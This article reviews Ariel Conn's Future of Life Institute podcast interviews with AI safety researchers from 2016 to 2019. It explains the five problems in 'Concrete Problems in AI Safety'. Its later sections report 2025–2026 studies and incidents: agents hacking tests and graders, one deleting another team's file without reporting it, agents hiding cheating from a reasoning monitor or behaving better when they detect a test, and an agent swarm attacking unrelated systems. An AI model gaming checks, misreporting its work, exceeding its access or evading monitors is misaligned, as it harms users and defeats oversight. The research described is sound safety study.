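# Ariel Conn's Future of Life Institute podcast interviews with AI safety researchers, 2016–2019

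## The podcast and how Conn framed its questions

From 2015 to 2019, Ariel Conn oversaw media and outreach at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She began hosting its monthly podcast in July 2016, and some of her guests worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm its makers didn't intend. Six of those interviews, published between August 2016 and January 2019, show the field at an early stage, before chatbots made its concerns familiar to the public.

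In a staff profile, Future of Life Institute's *Ariel Conn*, Conn describes taking a degree in English, working in advertising and marketing, going back for degrees in physics and geophysics, and studying earthquakes for a couple of years before she turned to science communication. Her full title at the institute was Director of Communications/Outreach and Weapons Policy Advisor. (The dates of her time there come from a shorter biography, also titled Future of Life Institute's *Ariel Conn*.) She therefore asked questions as an informed layperson, on behalf of an organisation that wanted the field to grow.

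According to Kumar (2018), in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*, the podcast covered AI and autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, with a new episode on the last business day of each month. The early episodes listed in Future of Life Institute's *AI Breakthroughs With Ian Goodfellow And Richard Mallah* begin with an interview with Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes. They also include one on whether an earthquake could threaten all of humanity, a topic close to Conn's earlier work. By the autumn of 2019, climate had taken over her schedule. FLI counts 27 episodes of *Not Cool*, her climate series, between September and November.

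Conn's podcast is easy to confuse with the AI Alignment Podcast, which her colleague Lucas Perry launched in April 2018. Perry's series dealt only with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. According to FLI's dated list, his first guest was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, who discussed how a machine might infer human preferences from behaviour. Later guests included the philosopher Peter Singer, who discussed whether moral facts exist. Perry went deeper into technical work and moral philosophy than Conn did, and most of his episodes ran past an hour. FLI put both series into one feed, so Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast* archive mixes them, and one has to look for "Ariel" or "Lucas" in the descriptions to tell them apart. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, appeared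 on both.

These are the six episodes:

| Date | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2016 | Dario Amodei (OpenAI), Seth Baum (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) | A research agenda for AI safety |
| 31 January 2017 | Ian Goodfellow (OpenAI), Richard Mallah (FLI) | AI in 2016 |
| 31 January 2018 | Richard Mallah (FLI), Chelsea Finn (UC Berkeley) | AI in 2017 |
| 28 February 2018 | Meia Chita-Tegmark (FLI), Lucas Perry (FLI) | Value alignment |
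| 30 March 2018 | Shahar Avin (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk), Victoria Krakovna (FLI co-founder) | Malicious use and accidents |
| 31 January 2019 | David Krueger (University of Montreal), Roman Yampolskiy (University of Louisville) | AI in 2018 |

Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, appeared on both *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah* (Conn, 2017) and *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), so eleven people made the twelve appearances.

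Most of Conn's other AI guests in these years came from policy. Play Podcasts lists Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe on balancing near-term and long-term risks (November 2017), Allan Dafoe and Jessica Cussins on how governments might govern AI (August 2018), and Paul Scharre and Mike Horowitz on automation in nuclear forces (September 2018). In 2019 she spoke with Baobao Zhang about a survey of American attitudes to AI (January), Ashley Llorens and Francesca Rossi about putting safety and ethics into practice (May), and Helen Toner and Elsa Kania about AI in China (August). Charlie Oliver and Randi Williams discussed involving the wider public in June 2018. Other episodes in 2016, 2018 and 2019 covered lethal autonomous weapons.

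### The vocabulary

FLI published a glossary with its August 2016 podcast episode, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, for listeners who might not know the field. The later interviews use most of the same terms.

In machine learning, a program improves through data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. FLI's example is AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, though none of its programmers could have done so. AlphaGo played a great many games and adjusted itself after wins and losses. This repeated adjustment is called training. Reinforcement learning is training through positive and negative feedback on actions, which the glossary compares to training a dog.

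The term that matters most for AI safety is "objective function". FLI defines it as the goal of the program, which for AlphaGo was to win. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, is more exact. It describes a model as a box with adjustable knobs, possibly many millions of them. The objective function scores each setting of the knobs, and training searches for settings that score well. On this account, the objective function is a measure somebody chose, and it effectively becomes the system's goal whether or not it captures what that person wanted. Winning at Go is both the measure and what the person wanted, but the measure chosen for a house-cleaning robot may differ from what its owner wants. Much of what Conn's guests said concerns that gap.

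The glossary then sorts AI by breadth. Narrow AI performs one specific task. Siri, for example, can look things up but cannot write a book. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans in capability and range, and superintelligence is smarter than humans in all fields. The glossary does not include existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Conn later told two guests that FLI tended to focus on such risks.

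FLI also forecast that more advanced AI systems could start to appear "within the next 10-30years", that is, between 2026 and 2046. Two months later the National Science and Technology Council called machines with intelligence as broad as a human's "very unlikely" within 20 years, though it noted that expert guesses ran from 2030 to centuries away. The two forecasts are closer than the Council's more cautious wording suggests, because FLI was predicting only "advanced" AI. Its glossary counts a program as advanced once its capabilities expand, a bar so low that the forecast could hardly fail. The forecast has come true at the early edge of its window, since single models now write prose, program software and prove theorems, and the glossary's one-task definition of narrow AI no longer fits them.

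The glossary lists the short-term concerns as jobs, bias, transparency and control over systems after release (Microsoft had recently had trouble with a chatbot called Tay). It describes long-term concerns as mostly "similar", but with more damaging results. Conn based her introduction to the episode on the same idea.

### The White House symposia and overpopulation on Mars

In 2016 the White House held a series of public meetings on AI, and Conn watched four of them. Conn (2016) opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* by recalling how struck she was that researchers there kept insisting that talks should stick to short-term issues, and "they definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". Yet when they described their own work, they brought up control, transparency and bias. She said those are problems for both today's systems and more advanced ones,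 and asked why people worried about which of the two to focus on.

*The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Conn's written account from June (Conn, 2016), can be used to check this, at least for the first two meetings. It is milder and names the speakers. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term worries, opened by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later. Then, answering an audience question, he predicted that as software grew more complex "we will see more unexpected behavior". Kate Crawford spoke about accountability and about programs that act as black boxes. Pedro Domingos pointed out that learning systems often fail in ways people do not. One team building smarter traffic lights had at first forgotten about pedestrians.

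That supports the pattern Conn described, though she overstated the refusal when she spoke. In June she had written of "many of the speakers", chiefly at the first meeting, and the third meeting was to be about safety and control. The same pattern appears in the public's written responses to the White House, extracts of which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on long-term AI risk, collected in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). AAAI, an association of AI researchers, said in its response that most of the field was sceptical about superintelligence, and warned against "false perceptions of threat". It also said that research on safer AI was urgently needed, and treated loss of control as an ordinary engineering problem.

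Conn then challenged Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. She answered that overpopulation is a real issue, and if we can solve it now so that it is not a problem later, "why would we not do that?" She granted that cost might be a reason not to.

The reply that overpopulation on Earth deserves attention misses what Ng meant. His remark comes from a Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*, which Siegel (2015) reposted under the same title on 27 February 2015. Ng chose Mars because nobody lives there. He thought overpopulation might be a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, once people have colonised the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He also saw no realistic path from the software he was building to software that would "turn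 evil". He was still making the comparison a year later. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reports him adding that he did not mind if other people formed committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to sit on one.

Her earlier observation is a stronger reply to Ng, who argues that the danger is remote and that nobody knows how to work on it yet. If the distant problems are of the same kind as the ones researchers already meet in the laboratory, his second claim is wrong, because researchers can work on those problems now. The observation doesn't address his first claim, but later events have undercut it. In August 2026, FLI's newsletter led with a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI, which didn't involve a machine turning evil but happened much sooner than hundreds of years from now.

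However, problems of "the same kind" can still differ in whether you get a second try. You can correct an opaque program after it misjudges a loan application. Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, argued in one of the responses MIRI collected that machine learning had advanced by building things and seeing what happens, and that nobody should approach superintelligent machines that way. If he is right, solving the near-term problem doesn't necessarily give you a method for solving the long-term one.

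The similarity also doesn't imply that people should start talking about superintelligence. The National Science and Technology Council accepted something close to Conn's premise, that the right near-to-medium-term policies were almost the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified. It concluded that those fears "should have little impact on current policy", though it recommended some research on longer-term capabilities. The premise can logically support both Conn's aim of ending the embarrassment about long-term questions and the White House's decision to leave them mostly alone.

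### Two ways of hosting

After setting up the puzzle, Conn said, "Seth, I'll turn this over to you now," and Baum asked all the questions until she came back to thank both men. Baum had thought about AI risk for years and was good at slowing Amodei down, repeating his points in plainer words and offering comparisons (a genie who grants exactly the wish you made, a child who writes "the answer" in the answer box). But Baum already agreed that safety research mattered, and he hardly challenged Amodei. He came closest when he wondered aloud whether a cleaning robot's mistakes would really be so hard to train away.

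Conn did the interviewing herself in February 2018. Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018) opens with the sentence "I believe that harming animals is bad." A vegetarian and a meat-eater could both say this honestly but mean different things by "harming", which raises the question of which of them an AI should learn from. The next example is King Midas, who asked for everything to turn to gold but did not want that to include his daughter or his food. Then a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as fast as possible", meaning as fast as the law allows, perhaps with a little speeding, rather than as fast as is physically possible. The examples illustrate two separate difficulties, that people disagree about values and that they leave most of what they want unsaid. They also continue Conn's argument from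 2016, and she remarked that all of this arises with a car, before she had even mentioned AGI.

After that, her questions were open-ended, and five of them contain the words "I was hoping you could". She asked what value alignment is, who should be part of the discussion, what should happen next, and what gave her guests hope. Such questions let guests explain their views at length but seldom press them to commit to a position. She also asked some sharper questions, such as whether value alignment could ever be fully solved. She read out a line from the philosopher Paula Boddington suggesting that if we need AI to improve our moral decisions, insisting on permanent human control looks doubtful. Perry replied that with sufficiently moral machines there might be little point in keeping control. After Chita-Tegmark objected that control matters a great deal in the meantime, Conn thanked them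 and moved on.

### How much weight the interviews bear

A transcript like this is good evidence of what a researcher was willing to say in public on a given date, which is useful because views in the field have changed so much. It doesn't establish whether the claim was true or whether colleagues agreed. When Baum asked if anyone in AI research had pushed back against safety work as such, Amodei said he had not met anyone who did. His answer is evidence only about the people he had talked to. A survey is better evidence of the field's opinion, though not of what will happen. In one survey of AI researchers, which the White House report cites in a passage MIRI reprinted, half the respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more.

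Quotations from the transcripts need care because the speaker labels can be wrong. Conn's August 2016 transcript puts Amodei's whole explanation of reward hacking, in which a system scores well while defeating the purpose of the score, under Baum's name.

Four of the eleven guests belonged to FLI. Mallah and Perry worked there, Chita-Tegmark was a co-founder, and Future of Life Institute's *Navigating AI Safety* introduces Krakovna as another co-founder. Four of the six episodes feature at least one of them. FLI attached a note to the August 2016 interview saying that its interviews "do not necessarily represent FLI's opinions or views". That is reasonable for Amodei, but it means less in February 2018, when the host and both guests belonged to FLI, much of the conversation was about a workshop FLI had helped to organise, and Conn quoted a book that, as she told listeners, had FLI funding.

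## A research agenda explained: Dario Amodei and Seth Baum, 2016

When Dario Amodei spoke to Seth Baum in August 2016, he had just left Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, for OpenAI. (He now runs Anthropic, an AI company he co-founded.) The episode took its title from a paper that had come out that June. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI. FLI's written transcript wrongly places Paul Christiano of Berkeley at Stanford and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford at OpenAI.

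According to the paper's acknowledgements, an FLI grant supported Christiano, though nobody mentioned this in the interview. The acknowledgements also list David Krueger, Victoria Krakovna, Ian Goodfellow and Chelsea Finn, all of whom later appeared on Conn's podcast.

Amodei told Baum that he came to the subject through his work on speech recognition. A recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented Americans could be almost as good as a person, yet do terribly on accented or noisy speech. His later work at Google reinforced his impression that such systems fail unpredictably. About a year before the interview, Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He blamed both the classifier and its training data, and pointed out that the software had no way to detect that the label was offensive. More recently he had taken up reinforcement learning, which Google was using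 to control power in its data centres. He thought that more can go wrong once a system acts on physical things, and that most of these problems are quite mundane.

Amodei found a fair amount of earlier work, but it was "scattered" across parts of the field that had little to do with one another, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. ("Scattered" is the word in the recording of Conn's episode; FLI's transcript prints "staggered".) He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers from outside machine learning who had long warned about AI smarter than humans. He found them thought-provoking, but wanted to stick to systems that people could build now or in the next few years. The paper was meant to fall between these two bodies of work, reviewing existing research and setting an agenda for what to do next.

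### Three places where things go wrong

Amodei first sorted the problems by where in the process a designer's intention gets lost. In the simplest case, the designer writes down the wrong objective function, and the system does well at that instead of at what the designer intended.

In the second case, the designer knows the right objective, or could find out by asking a person, but checking it often is impractical. Baum took this to mean a system that has good goals but struggles to reach them. Amodei corrected him, saying the problem is the system's limited ability to tell what the goal is. If the aim is to keep somebody happy, a machine can't ask that person after every small action, so it needs a proxy that is easier to check, and that proxy may be inaccurate.

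In the third case, the objective is right but the system does harm because it hasn't learned enough. Amodei described this as harm done before training is complete. That description is too narrow, because distributional shift, one of the two problems he put in this category, usually appears after training, when a system is in use. The category is broader in the paper's overview, where it includes bad decisions that result from insufficient or poorly chosen data, so both problems fit.

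### The five problems

The first problem is avoiding negative side effects. Amodei's example is a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on moving the box, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way. In an invented scoring scheme, moving the box earns 10 points and each step subtracts 0.1. Going straight through the vase takes five steps and scores 9.5, while going round it takes eight and scores 9.2, so the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.3 points. If the designer subtracts 2 points for breakage, the direct route scores 7.5 and the robot goes round.

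That fixes only the accident the designer thought of. Suppose the longer route runs over a power socket, which the robot shorts out. Nobody listed a penalty for sockets, so the route still scores 9.2 and the robot takes it. Amodei and colleagues give sockets and damaged walls as examples, and argue that a designer may not be able to identify and penalise every possible disruption. People avoid such accidents because they have common sense. Amodei said that a parent driving a child to school also takes care not to run anyone over, though nobody would list that as part of the task.

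A single general penalty for changing the room would replace the list, but it is hard to define. A robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its original state will also try to stop other people from changing it. You could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is already carrying something heavy. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalising the robot's power to affect its surroundings. A crude version of this penalty might lead the robot to destroy the vase immediately, to remove the option of breaking it later.

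In reward hacking, the second problem, a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. A designer who wants a clean room might score a robot on how little dirt it sees. The robot could then close its eyes, or shovel the mess into a closet as a dishonest human cleaner might. The glossary on Conn's episode page gives a weaker example, in which a robot throws away all messes so that it can't see them anymore. That is roughly what a cleaning robot is supposed to do.

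In the paper, Amodei and colleagues argue that these failures have general causes and should not each be blamed on an incompetent designer. One cause is that a robot sees only part of the office, so its designer has to base rewards on what it sees. Another is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

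"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests ten partial remedies for reward hacking. One is for developers to plant "trip wires", weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and watch whether the system exploits them. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable system might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm.

In the example for scalable oversight, the robot has to decide which objects in a room to throw away. It could ask about each one and always be right, but nobody would buy a robot that asks questions every two minutes. It needs to ask a few times and work out the rest, which can be subtle. A concert ticket, for example, is rubbish if the concert was yesterday but valuable if it is tomorrow. When Baum doubted that this would be so hard to train, Amodei said he was fairly optimistic about the cleaning robot and had meant it as a parable.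 The experiment proposed in the paper gives a learning system its reward in only 10% of episodes, chosen at random, to test whether it learns nearly as fast as one that gets its reward every time.

Safe exploration is the problem of how a robot can try things in order to learn without doing something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei added that real robot helicopters have this difficulty, since one that experiments badly with its propellers crashes and can't learn anything more. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but like the list of penalties, this fix works only when there are few dangers and the designers know them all. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that a little knowledge often helps a lot. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

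The last problem is robustness to distributional shift. The example in the interview is a robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office. (The paper gives the example in both directions, and adds an office pet that the robot washes with soap.) Amodei wanted the system to do reasonably well in the new setting and to notice that the setting is new. He returned to the photo software, which he thought should have recognised that it was looking at something unfamiliar and been careful about assigning a label. FLI's transcript misquotes him as saying "It's not only possible to respond appropriately" to something totally new. In the recording he says it's "not always possible", which is why he wanted systems at least to recognise novelty.

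### The case for experiments first

Amodei thought the extreme scenarios described by people worried about superintelligence might come about eventually, and he was glad somebody was thinking about them. In his view, Bostrom's scenarios were largely the paper's own problems, especially side effects and reward hacking, in a system more powerful than humans. He called his disagreement with these people "tactical". He wanted problems he could test, because science had gained a lot from the "empirical feedback loop", in which you guess that a system has a fault, test it, find you were partly right and try again. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of his views from the following summer, he holds that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve today's problems, and that people can work on it like any other machine learning.

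This is a good argument for starting with experiments, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that mistakes will do little enough harm for researchers to learn from them. Andrew Critch's objection from the same summer, that nobody should build superintelligent machines just to see what happens, applies to this cycle of experiment and correction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" partly concedes the point. It says that reward hacking in simple systems can be corrected "without too much harm" but may become more severe in agents that act over longer periods.

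The other assumption is that researchers can learn about strong systems by studying weak ones, which is in tension with Amodei's later writing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He likens it to trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". The systems of 2016 were weaker still. He does think, though, that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

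Both views can be partly right. The problems the paper describes did carry over to later systems, and researchers still cite it when they define reward hacking. The remedies it proposes have been less successful. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small test environments and ran two learning algorithms in them. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well. As expected, they failed where that reward left out part of what the designers wanted, because neither had any mechanism for handling the omission.

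### The reception, and who would do the work

Two months after publication, Amodei said the response to the paper he had co-written was better than he expected. By his account, press stories treated the authors as serious engineers asking what could go wrong, and didn't mention the Terminator. He said Oren Etzioni, the sceptic who had opened the first White House meeting Conn watched, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought doubters like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper gave them problems they could work on. He said the long-term risk community was "pretty positive as well", despite the paper's focus on nearer problems.

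He also promised follow-up papers on real systems, and one appeared within a year. The show notes to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) list a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, with Amodei and Christiano among its authors. The paper is most relevant to scalable oversight.

Baum, who worked on risk and policy, asked who is legally liable when such a system does harm. The programmers of the photo software didn't intend the insult, so it seemed wrong to treat them as if they had. Yet systems like this are "almost by design" bound to behave unpredictably, and he expected many more cases. Amodei didn't take up the question in 2016, but he did in November 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that AI companies should answer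 for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them. This standard deals with Baum's worry about intention, because carelessness is enough, but it doesn't settle how much care is reasonable when a system's makers know they can't predict what it will do.

Baum also worried about indifference to social effects. He recalled that when he brought them up as an engineer, his colleagues in effect replied, "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." He also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Amodei had heard colleagues say that social effects were someone else's job. He didn't much mind, because research is specialised and he thought even a large part of the field could take that attitude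 so long as enough others did not. He thought too few people had been working on safety a year earlier, but that the number was becoming healthier.

Amodei hoped that ordinary research incentives would take care of the rest, with interesting results drawing people in and overcrowding sending some of them elsewhere. "That may be too optimistic," he added. Baum thought it might be, since in his experience researchers don't always go where the need is and can crowd into a popular area. Baum had the stronger argument, because the incentives Amodei described draw researchers to interesting problems but have no obvious way of directing them to urgent ones.

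### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Of the five problems, reward hacking now has the most evidence from systems that people use. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) found that leading coding models tend to obtain the answers to hard tasks instead of deriving them, and that some exploited a benchmark even though they could detect that they were in one.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan that cover 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one failure, which resembles the vase example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

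Low cheating rates may partly measure how well a model recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through a set of such trip wires and found that it cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. In one environment, adding a line stating that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had only reduced the previous version's cheating from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the result is close to what the 2016 paper warned of.

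The most thorough experiments concern agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, though about four-fifths used a single OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. In most team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show which submissions the system had accepted.

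| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance caused much of the cheating. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. In networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held cheating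 to 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked far less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record carried no label.

Some of the results are more reassuring. The habit carried over to a new problem within one conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that started with an empty record), but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, nobody cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But peralice found the same model cheating about 30% of the time elsewhere, so its behavior here may reflect this kind of task more than the model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

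These results don't fit the picture Amodei and Baum shared in 2016, of machines that follow instructions too literally. Baum's genie does exactly what you ask, so the remedy is to ask more carefully, but Vaid's agents broke a written rule. Penalizing cheating can make matters worse. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid describes, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. Once they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Vaid advises accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see, which again leaves the designer to choose a good measure.

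### Amodei as head of Anthropic

Amodei still dates his work on AI risk to the 2016 paper, which he links to in the opening paragraph of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he describes Anthropic's team as "fairly empirically minded". He also remains impatient with some of the people who warn about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he complains about both quasi-religious thinking about the risks and demands for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

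He has since changed his view of how much time the feedback loop needs. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. This was reward hacking outside the laboratory, and he feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

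In Part 2 he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the legislation he proposes. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a dangerous model, even one meant only for internal use. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and how fast the whole industry advances. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones, and has postponed training its next model from November to January.

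In 2016 Amodei hoped that the normal dynamics of research would bring enough people to the problem. He still relies on something similar in his "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose the company with better safety practices and its rivals copy them. But he no longer thinks that is enough, because one company that defects can put everyone at risk. Mowshowitz welcomes much of the proposed legislation but objects to the reasoning behind it. He thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He also calls Anthropic's own standard "still woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think a race towards it justifies speeding up AI. Amodei partly concedes this in the essay, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

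## Reviews of the year in AI, 2016 to 2018

Amodei wanted safety research to learn from working systems. Each January from 2017 to 2019, Conn asked two researchers which of the past year's results mattered. The first two conversations were mostly about new AI capabilities. The third included discussion of three papers that proposed ways to supervise AI on work people can't check themselves.

### 2016: AlphaGo, translation and invented pictures

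For her January 2017 review, Conn picked two results that had made headlines: AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Google's new translation system. Most researchers had thought a win at Go was still years away. She wanted to know why it had come early and when ordinary people would notice the technology.

No computer can win at Go by working out every possibility, because each turn offers hundreds of moves, compared with about thirty in chess. Mallah explained how AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, got round this. One neural network suggests promising moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A search then tries out some thousands of continuations, far fewer than the chess computer Deep Blue needed. Goodfellow was more struck that AlphaGo, after learning to predict experts' moves, played against itself until it was better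 than the experts. He said that the exciting results from 2012 to 2015 were machines copying human abilities, and that in 2016 machines began to exceed them.

He also stressed that the ideas were old. Arthur Samuel had a program playing checkers against itself in 1959. A Toronto team set off the current boom in 2012 by winning an image-recognition contest with half the runner-up's error rate. The team's algorithms had all existed in the 1980s, and they succeeded in 2012 because of greater computing power, more data and decades of refinement.

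Goodfellow's invention, the generative adversarial network (GAN), also relies on a contest. One network generates pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Mallah said that pictures generated from text had gone from a fuzzy 16 or 32 pixels across to about 256 in a year. Chemists had begun to use similar models to propose drug molecules. Goodfellow cautioned that such models mostly produce more molecules like the ones they were trained on, whereas people want better ones.

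The translation system closed slightly more than half the gap between older software and human translators. It also developed a shared internal code for meaning, so it could translate between Japanese and Korean even though it had only seen each paired with English. Goodfellow concluded that training one system on many tasks can improve it at all of them. OpenAI was trying the same thing with Universe, a platform where a single agent could learn to play many computer games using the keyboard and mouse.

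The work he connected most directly with safety was on fooling machine learning systems. He and colleagues had made images that misled an object recogniser even when it saw them through a camera, and another team had defeated face recognition with oddly coloured glasses. He valued this research as "a concrete path" to studying harder problems of control. It is relevant even to failures that involve no attacker, such as those of Amodei's cleaning robot. When a system is trained to score well with an automated judge, the training rewards it for finding inputs that the judge misreads, much as an attacker would.

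Near the end, Conn asked whether anything worried them. Goodfellow feared that automating jobs would create a great many losers and a few people who "really win big". Mallah agreed, and was also "slightly concerned" about how fast systems were becoming general. He wondered at what point developers should have to use all of the 200 or so safety techniques that he and others could list, though he didn't think AI had reached that point. Conn didn't ask how he would know when it had. She said she wanted to end on a positive note and asked what made them hopeful.

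### 2017: learning without people, and learning from them

A year later Conn let Mallah and Finn choose the topics, and only one of them, AlphaZero, had been big news. Its predecessor AlphaGo had first learned from human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules, taught itself Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and played Go better than the original AlphaGo. Finn suggested that removing human input and human biases might lead to more capable systems in general.

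Conn asked how to get from a world of strict rules to the "much messier real world", and Finn gave two answers at different points in the conversation. The first was that a computer can simulate a board game perfectly, so a program can practise for many lifetimes, but nobody can simulate the physical world that well. Robotics laboratories have a limited number of robots, hospitals have a limited number of patients, and failures do more harm. She later added that the real world "doesn't just give you a score function". This limits the lesson she drew from AlphaZero. Programmers could leave people out of its training because the rules of Go settle who has won, but somebody has to tell a table-setting robot what counts as a well-set table.

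Both guests had picked papers on how to tell an AI system what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Amodei, Christiano and others, followed the 2016 agenda. In its method, a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair. Mallah compared this to an optometrist asking which lens looks clearer. The system learns a reward function from these choices and then trains on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

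The other paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), deals with situations the designer never thought about. Its system treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted only in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer was thinking of grass and dirt and the robot encounters lava, the robot assumes the reward says nothing reliable about lava and avoids it.

Finn said that if a system succeeded in optimising for your preferences, you could "basically guarantee" behaviour you'd be happy with. That is too strong, because people can only judge what they see. In OpenAI's account of the preference work, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

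Finn's own research was on meta-learning, or learning how to learn. People can recognise Segways after being shown just one, because they have spent their lives learning to recognise objects. Finn wanted robots to reuse experience in the same way, and some could already handle a new object after one demonstration. Goodfellow, by contrast, had needed over 10 million labelled images to teach a system to read street numbers. Another branch of meta-learning automates the choice of settings for a learning algorithm, which Finn described as "kind of taking the job of the machine learning researcher".

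Mallah chose a program that learned to translate words without seeing any translated documents. When Conn asked for an explanation that didn't mention vector spaces, he replied, "That's difficult." He then explained, with her help, that the program maps how the words of each language relate to one another, and that the two maps have similar enough shapes for it to rotate one to fit the other.

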